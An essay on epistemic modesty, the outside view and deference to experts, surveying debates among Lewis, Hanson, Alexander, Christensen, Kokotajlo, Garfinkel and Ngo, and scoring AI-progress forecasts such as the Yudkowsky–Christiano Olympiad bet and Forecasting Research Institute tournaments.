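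The gain from crowds is more fragile, because people who have read the same newspapers and sat through the same lectures tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n people's guesses is √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n) times one person's error. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is √0.505, or about 71%. Independent guesses would reduce it to 10%. Adding another million people would barely help, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that everyone shares.

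Modesty can also make people's opinions correlated, which weakens the case for deferring to them. Suppose Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and announces 0.6, while Adam sticks to 0.8. Charlie, a third peer, looks at the tree and privately arrives at 0.4. The three private opinions were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.53. But Charlie hears 0.8 and 0.6, averages them with his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. In a large group that defers a lot, people could settle on a view that hardly anyone would have reached alone.

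Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences and say which one you are reporting. Beatrice can say that by her own lights the chance is 0.4, but that her *all-things-considered credence*, after allowing for Adam's opinion, is 0.6. Other people should use the first number when they average opinions, and she should act on the second. This also answers the complaint that modest people would never discover anything, since Beatrice can spend years developing a theory she thinks is probably wrong. Lewis's example is Scott Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner writes that he forms his own view of monetary policy without regard to the consensus, but that he ought to carry out the consensus policy if somebody made him dictator.

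The two credences seem to me the most useful part of Lewis's essay, and a person can adopt them without accepting the rest. He also makes a good point about people who find a flaw in the experts. They may be right that ideology distorts economics, but it distorts amateurs' views too, and amateurs know less economics. A student who learns in an introductory class why a minimum wage must destroy jobs should notice that professional economists all know the argument and are still divided.

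Lewis has more trouble identifying the experts. He gives the existence of God a credence of 0.1 and, unlike the modest man Yudkowsky pressed on the question, explains his answer. He discounts ordinary believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible, but making them required him to reason about particular groups and their motives. He admits that this kind of weighing starts to look like the inside view.

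### Hanson's objection

*Why Be Contrarian?* (Hanson, 2017), a review of Yudkowsky's book, calls it "really two separate books." Hanson thinks the larger one, on why institutions fail, is excellent, and he adds examples of his own. Officials sometimes choose motorway signs to please residents who want less traffic, so a driver with a map can find a better route than the signs show. Investors who buy an index fund can do better than the professionals who advise them.

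But a driver with a map isn't judging a dispute between experts. Yudkowsky says readers can often pick the right side in such a dispute, but Hanson can't find Yudkowsky's argument for this. If institutions are broken, people may do better by acting for themselves, but it doesn't follow that a reader can tell which of two disagreeing economists is right. Hanson says the reader would have to be more meta-rational than the economists, not just more meta-rational than the general public.

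Yudkowsky thinks some habits and knowledge are signs of good judgment, such as using Bayes's rule, knowing about sunk costs and practising ways to correct one's biases. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that these signs work, or that they work well enough to justify so much disagreement. How well a sign works depends partly on how many unreliable people also show it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people are reliable judges, and that 90% of them show a given sign, as do 60% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 180 reliable people and 480 unreliable ones would show it, so someone who shows it has a 27% chance of being reliable, only slightly above the original 20%. If only 10% of the unreliable people showed it, the chance would be 69%. Nobody has measured the real figures, and someone who has only just learned Bayes's rule is poorly placed to estimate them.

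Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky's real belief is that he and his friends care more about the truth than other people do. Hanson points out that people on many sides of many disputes believe this about themselves. He makes one large exception, for people trying to make a major advance. They may do well to assume that they are better than average, at least on that topic, because otherwise they would never attempt it.

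A LessWrong post, *Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, replies that the two books are really one. On this reading, the first half teaches readers when to trust experts by looking at what the experts gain from being right, which is the knowledge Hanson says is missing. The reply has some merit, because a reader who knows that central bankers lose nothing when growth is slow has a reason to take their critics more seriously. But the critics may disagree among themselves, and the bankers' incentives don't show which critic is right.

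In the discussion under the post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Hanson demands a proof that nobody asks of experts. He adds that you can learn something from your own analysis without being better than the experts, as long as you have noticed something they haven't taken into account. I agree, but this only justifies moving some way from the expert view, whereas Yudkowsky's readers are supposed to decide which side is right.

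### Time-shares and Warren Buffett

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) defends the outside view with a story about his father, who kept getting talked into attending sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of holiday homes). He left each one convinced that he should buy. The family would remind him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it. He would answer that the salespeople had explained that this one had no hidden problems, and the family would point out that time-share salespeople are very convincing liars. Eventually he accepted that he was a typical member of the group "people impressed with time-share presentations" and didn't buy, even though he still found the presentations persuasive.

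Alexander thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to judge modesty by whether modest people outperform him and do great things, because modesty is meant to keep people from hurting themselves. He writes, "Every time my father doesn't buy a time-share, modesty has triumphed." He compares Yudkowsky to the rich author of an investment book who tells everyone to buy lots of stock and asks whether anyone ever became a billionaire by not buying it.

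This is a fair criticism of the test. But the story fits Yudkowsky's position better than Alexander suggests, because time-shares are like homework deadlines, where Yudkowsky recommends the outside view.

Alexander also gives an example where the outside view goes badly wrong. About half of Americans believe in creation, so half the people in the debate are mistaken, and the outside view seems to imply that an evolutionist should be only 50% confident. The evolutionist protests that his side has the best biologists. Someone determined to take the outside view answers that the creationists have the best preachers and know Genesis most thoroughly, and that both sides think themselves better qualified. Alexander thinks that sometimes the only correct response is to swear at this person.

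Yet the same response can be a disaster. *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* is about three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Jesus. Alexander imagines one of them explaining that the archangel Gabriel told him he was Jesus, whereas a second patient only saw a dove, which anyone could hallucinate. The second scoffs that hearing voices is a common symptom of schizophrenia. Alexander has likewise watched healthy people agree that most people get a skewed picture of politics from the media, then say that they themselves read Vox, which uses real statistics.

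The biologist and the patient both say that their evidence is special, and only the biologist is right. Alexander wanted the book to explain how to tell which of them you are. He found vague tips instead, and called this part of the book "basically a hit job on Outside Viewing." He also objects to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people use the outside view to defend the status hierarchy. If John has never taken a maths class and says he has solved a famous problem in computer science, people can doubt him without caring about his status. When such doubts turn out to be wrong, Alexander thinks it more likely that people have misapplied a rule that usually works.

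Yudkowsky's defence is partly that he wasn't writing for everyone. He expects his readers to be unusually rational, and to be harmed more by too much modesty than by too little. Alexander thinks that is probably true of them, but compares the book to one with the advice "always buy lots of stocks" that is addressed only to Warren Buffett. The LessWrong post has a better answer, which is to make bets and record the results, so that you can find out whether to trust your own judgement over other people's. This works well for someone who can make many predictions and see how they turn out, but it would have been slow to help Alexander's father, who would have had to buy a time-share to test his judgement.

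Peter McCluskey's *Book review* (2017) takes a position between the two. He has sometimes relied blindly on averages, as Yudkowsky complains people do, but he thinks Yudkowsky "goes a bit overboard" against the outside view. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) look for comparisons even when an event seems unique, and then combine them with an inside view. McCluskey trusts Tetlock over Yudkowsky on this subject. He also suspects that when Yudkowsky complains of reference class tennis, he is too sure that he understands his opponents. Combining the views is good advice, but a forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each one, and people who disagree about AI disagree about those weights.

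### Modesty about modesty

Most philosophers who study disagreement reject Lewis's strong modesty. It therefore seems that a modest person should defer to them and stop being modest.

In *Epistemic modesty* (2017), Richard Ngo, who came up with the symmetry argument without having read Lewis, ran into a related problem. Any way of reasoning might be flawed, so you should be a little less confident in its conclusions. But the more cautious reasoning might be flawed too, and so on, until you believe hardly anything. The corrections might shrink fast enough to leave you with some beliefs, but Ngo doubts it, because a single peer who disagrees is supposed to be able to move you from near certainty to 50%.

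Lewis admits he has no full answer. He suggests that the philosophers may only mean that you are entitled to hold your ground, not that doing so will make you more accurate. He also points out that other theories have problems when applied to themselves. Bayesians, for instance, run into difficulty if they ask how probable it is that Bayesianism is correct. For now, he proposes being modest about everything except modesty, which he concedes is inelegant.

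The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010. David Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, supports modesty but thinks the exemption goes against it. Two philosophers picked at random are likely to disagree on about half of a hundred standard questions. A philosopher who is confident of his answers to most of them must therefore think himself very lucky or exceptionally talented. Someone who was modest about every question except the theory of modesty would be claiming the same luck or talent on that one question.

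Christensen proposes instead that modest people can doubt modesty and still practise it. He imagines a student called Modini who is thinking about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted your choice. She is 95% confident that one should take both. Then she learns that just over 70% of decision theorists agree and more than 20% don't, and she lowers her confidence to 75%. Later, some senior students, who know more philosophy than she does, tell her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence that they might be wrong. Since she is modest, she decides the students are probably right. She now thinks her 75% confidence is irrational, but she keeps it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, and many think it can never be reasonable.

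Modini's natural defence is that she would rather be right than rational. Christensen likes this answer but doesn't think it works for everyone. Suppose the senior students also persuade a modest beginner, Armod, to measure the inaccuracy of a credence by its plain distance from the truth, where true is 1 and false is 0. Armod's credence is also 0.75. By his own estimate, its expected error is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. For a credence of 0.95, it is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275. He should therefore expect to be more accurate if he were more confident, so he can't use Modini's defence.

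But Christensen thinks he doesn't need a theory of accuracy. You can respond sensibly to a coin without one. If it lands heads 60% of the time, your credence in heads should be 0.6, even though a credence of 1 has a smaller expected error on this measure. Nor do you need a theory of accuracy to lose confidence in your arithmetic when you learn that you are short of oxygen, because you know that people in that state get sums wrong. Learning that a belief is irrational usually works the same way, since it usually means that your thinking has gone wrong. The senior students, however, say only that Modini's belief isn't authentically her own, which gives her no reason to think that she has misjudged the boxes.

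This shows that modest people can doubt modesty without being incoherent. The argument works less well against Yudkowsky, who objects that modest people discard relevant evidence and so make worse predictions, not that their beliefs are inauthentic. If people Modini had reason to trust told her that, they would be telling her that her thinking had gone wrong, much as if they had told her she was short of oxygen. By Christensen's own reasoning, it seems she would then have to change her mind about the boxes as well.

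## Whom to believe about AI

Most people who worry about AI don't study it for a living, so they have to decide how far to trust those who do. After 2017, the arguments over modesty and the outside view became arguments about how to make that decision.

### What people came to call the outside view

Someone once told Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, that people can only understand an AGI takeoff by taking the outside view, because no one has ever seen one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, and a takeoff is the period in which it quickly becomes far more capable.) Kokotajlo thought this reasoning was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there were many past takeoffs to learn from.

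In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed the meanings of “outside view” he remembered from hundreds of conversations. Some people meant extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts or averaging several methods. Others meant that they were correcting for a bias, or just that an idea sounded like science fiction. His list for “inside view” was equally mixed, ranging from detailed causal models to trusting a few respected people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines was on both lists.

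Kokotajlo complained that these methods don't deserve the outside view's good reputation, which came from studies of reference classes. He guessed that only 20% of uses of the term now involved a reference class. People who think their friends are biased towards early dates for AGI may add a few years to their own estimate and call that the outside view. But they choose the number of years by intuition, without looking for biases in the other direction.

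He also rejected an approach he had sometimes used himself, in which people combine outside-view methods with their own models, if they feel expert enough to have any, and weight them by gut feeling. He said Tetlock had never recommended this, and he referred readers to *Inadequate Equilibria* for a book-length case against it. He wanted people to drop both terms and name the method they were using. Yudkowsky persuaded him to add "analogy" to the list, for comparisons based on a few loosely similar cases.

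A later reviewer on LessWrong liked much of the post but thought it far too absolute, arguing that people also misuse the word "capitalism", yet it still refers to something. The reviewer had often made better predictions by remembering to take the outside view, and thought the slogan had mostly made conversations worse. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own advice because others had told him the slogan helped. Another reader kept both terms as labels for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that science favours either. That seems the best use of them, and it removes the borrowed authority that Kokotajlo objected to.

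### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky treated it as virtually certain that misaligned AI (AI with goals people don't want it to have) would kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, put the risk this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage. He noticed that the essay frightened many people although it contained no substantial new argument, and concluded that they were deferring to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

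His evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and that this would probably cause human extinction unless somebody built a superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also promoted Flare, a new programming language for the project, claiming it could solve problems that no other language realistically could.

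Garfinkel considers those two forecasts clearly wrong and some later ones overconfident. Debating Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that would then improve itself, all without much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and modern AI has needed vast amounts of both. But Hanson had praised Cyc, an attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had serious gaps. As far as Garfinkel knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

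Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked the list, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in it. He later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed the misses against Yudkowsky's long experience and originality, which left his main claim without enough support. He had formed a poor impression while reading old mailing lists, and had picked the examples that came to mind first.

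He still saw a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. When people compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he replied that few young people found an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within a decade. The forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes today. This is a fair reason to suspect overconfidence, but a list of misses can't show how often someone is wrong, because nobody has counted the correct predictions.

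Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had once come up with an argument for modesty, ended a comment on the post with "Modesty epistemology delenda est" (modest epistemology must be destroyed). He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He also saw effective altruists' strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the past decade as evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. That evidence is weaker than Ngo suggests if, as Garfinkel feared, many of them shifted because they were deferring.

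Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are overconfident.

### Deferring to a number or a worldview

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued with Ngo about how deferring would affect a funder's decisions. Suppose Yudkowsky is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone. By that estimate, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be without the threat from AI, because it matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone. By Shah's own estimate, which is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. A funder therefore badly needs to know whose estimate to use.

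Ngo replied that you can't borrow one of Yudkowsky's numbers and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky also seems to think that money can do very little about AI, so a funder who adopted his whole outlook wouldn't simply move the pandemic budget to AI. Ngo would correct the outlook for overconfidence and then give it a share of the weight. Take a project whose value depends on Yudkowsky's main claims being right, and suppose that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and Ngo 10%. Ngo halves the 90% to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight, and gives his own figure the other 70%:

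0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The project now looks about twice as good as it did using Ngo's figure alone. He considers that difference small compared with everything else a funder doesn't know.

Ngo is right that taking estimates one at a time can produce an incoherent view that nobody holds. But his calculation only works if you already know to halve the 90% and set the weight at 30%. Yudkowsky's track record is the obvious source for those numbers, so Ngo's method needs a fairer version of the list he was criticising.

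They agree more on everyday habits. Kokotajlo, much like Lewis, wants people to say whether they are giving their "independent impression" or deferring to others. Ngo adds that people who publish their independent impressions will look worse on a list like Garfinkel's than people who publish cautious, deferential views. Readers who then trust the cautious people more end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

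Garfinkel thinks non-experts should study the arguments but also defer to others. He suggests leaning towards the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk, while remembering that this group may overestimate the risk because of who chooses to join it. Deferring may not help much with predicting when AGI will arrive. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, compared five kinds of experts and found none of them especially reliable. All five had moved their estimates earlier, and 80,000 Hours concluded that their forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI before 2030.

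### The Olympiad forecasts

Comparing track records is easier when two people forecast the same event. In November 2021 Yudkowsky looked for such an event with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to advance more smoothly than he did. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

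Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to keep score in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did (16% against 8%), and would score log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would have given the outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%, and would score about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. A reader thought this far too strong, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

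Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his own estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether extending trends works, because there was almost no trend to extend. The two men had looked for a disagreement closer to their real dispute and hadn't found one that would be settled in time.

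In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question settled on yes, and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the contest was unusually easy except for one extremely hard problem, which neither model solved. Christiano had warned that an AI with four chances might well get an easy set. So Yudkowsky won his bit with some luck, and he too had thought this outcome might well not happen.

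### Superforecasters and experts

Two people and one bet are a very small sample. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. It has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers, and describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

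| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Yudkowsky's 16% looks good beside the last row, though the questions weren't worded identically.

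The experts' lead on AI may not come from understanding it better. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecast of carbon capture less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

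Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is good evidence for simple base rates, though many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules do best on those questions.

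People who follow AI closely predicted its progress in 2025 well. The newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, and Epoch AI scored them in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best AI scored 40.7%. They overestimated AI on a coding test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

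Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. Experts did better but still underestimated progress, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This counts against relying on general forecasting skill when AI is changing fast. But the comparison covers only one period of rapid progress, when anyone who always predicts rapid progress would look accurate.

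None of these results tests Yudkowsky's forecast of catastrophe. Someone who expected powerful AI soon but thought it would be easy to control had as much reason as he did to predict an Olympiad gold. The gold weakens one argument for not worrying, that powerful AI is a very long way off, but it can't show what such an AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people's accuracy about the near future correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero.

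AI forecasters have the same limitation. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly that success fades on less ordinary questions.

### What is a Millennium Problem like?

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven very hard mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially help solve one, by 2030. Matt Reynolds of the Forecasting Research Institute then discussed the question with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the project, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

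Reynolds suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, because mathematicians had solved one problem since 2000. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prize, about 100 years on average. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one more solution in five years is 1 − e^(−5/25), or about 18%. On Mayland's count, one solution had taken roughly 7 × 100 = 700 problem-years. Six unsolved problems over five years add 30 problem-years, which gives a chance of about 30/700, or 4%.

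Neither figure accounts for AI. Reynolds asked whether AI's rising scores on mathematics tests would make a better reference class, and Mayland said he didn't know, because the prize problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also suspected he might be overrating their difficulty because humans find them hard.

Mayland was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis meant it or was exaggerating. He settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The panel's median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

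Mayland had good reason to look beyond how fast humans had solved the problems without AI, since that pace may be a poor guide to a period when AI does much of the work. Yudkowsky had given the same reason for distrusting Moore's law once machines take over the engineering.

The panel's lower figure is also defensible. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which can't happen until two years after publication. Acceptance took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem mathematicians had solved, and the same wait would push acceptance of any proof published after 2023 past 2030. The institute's record is a reasonable reference class for how long acceptance takes, even if the age of the problems is a poor guide to how fast AI can find a proof. Mayland thought these rules might explain why the panel's estimates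 were so much lower than his.
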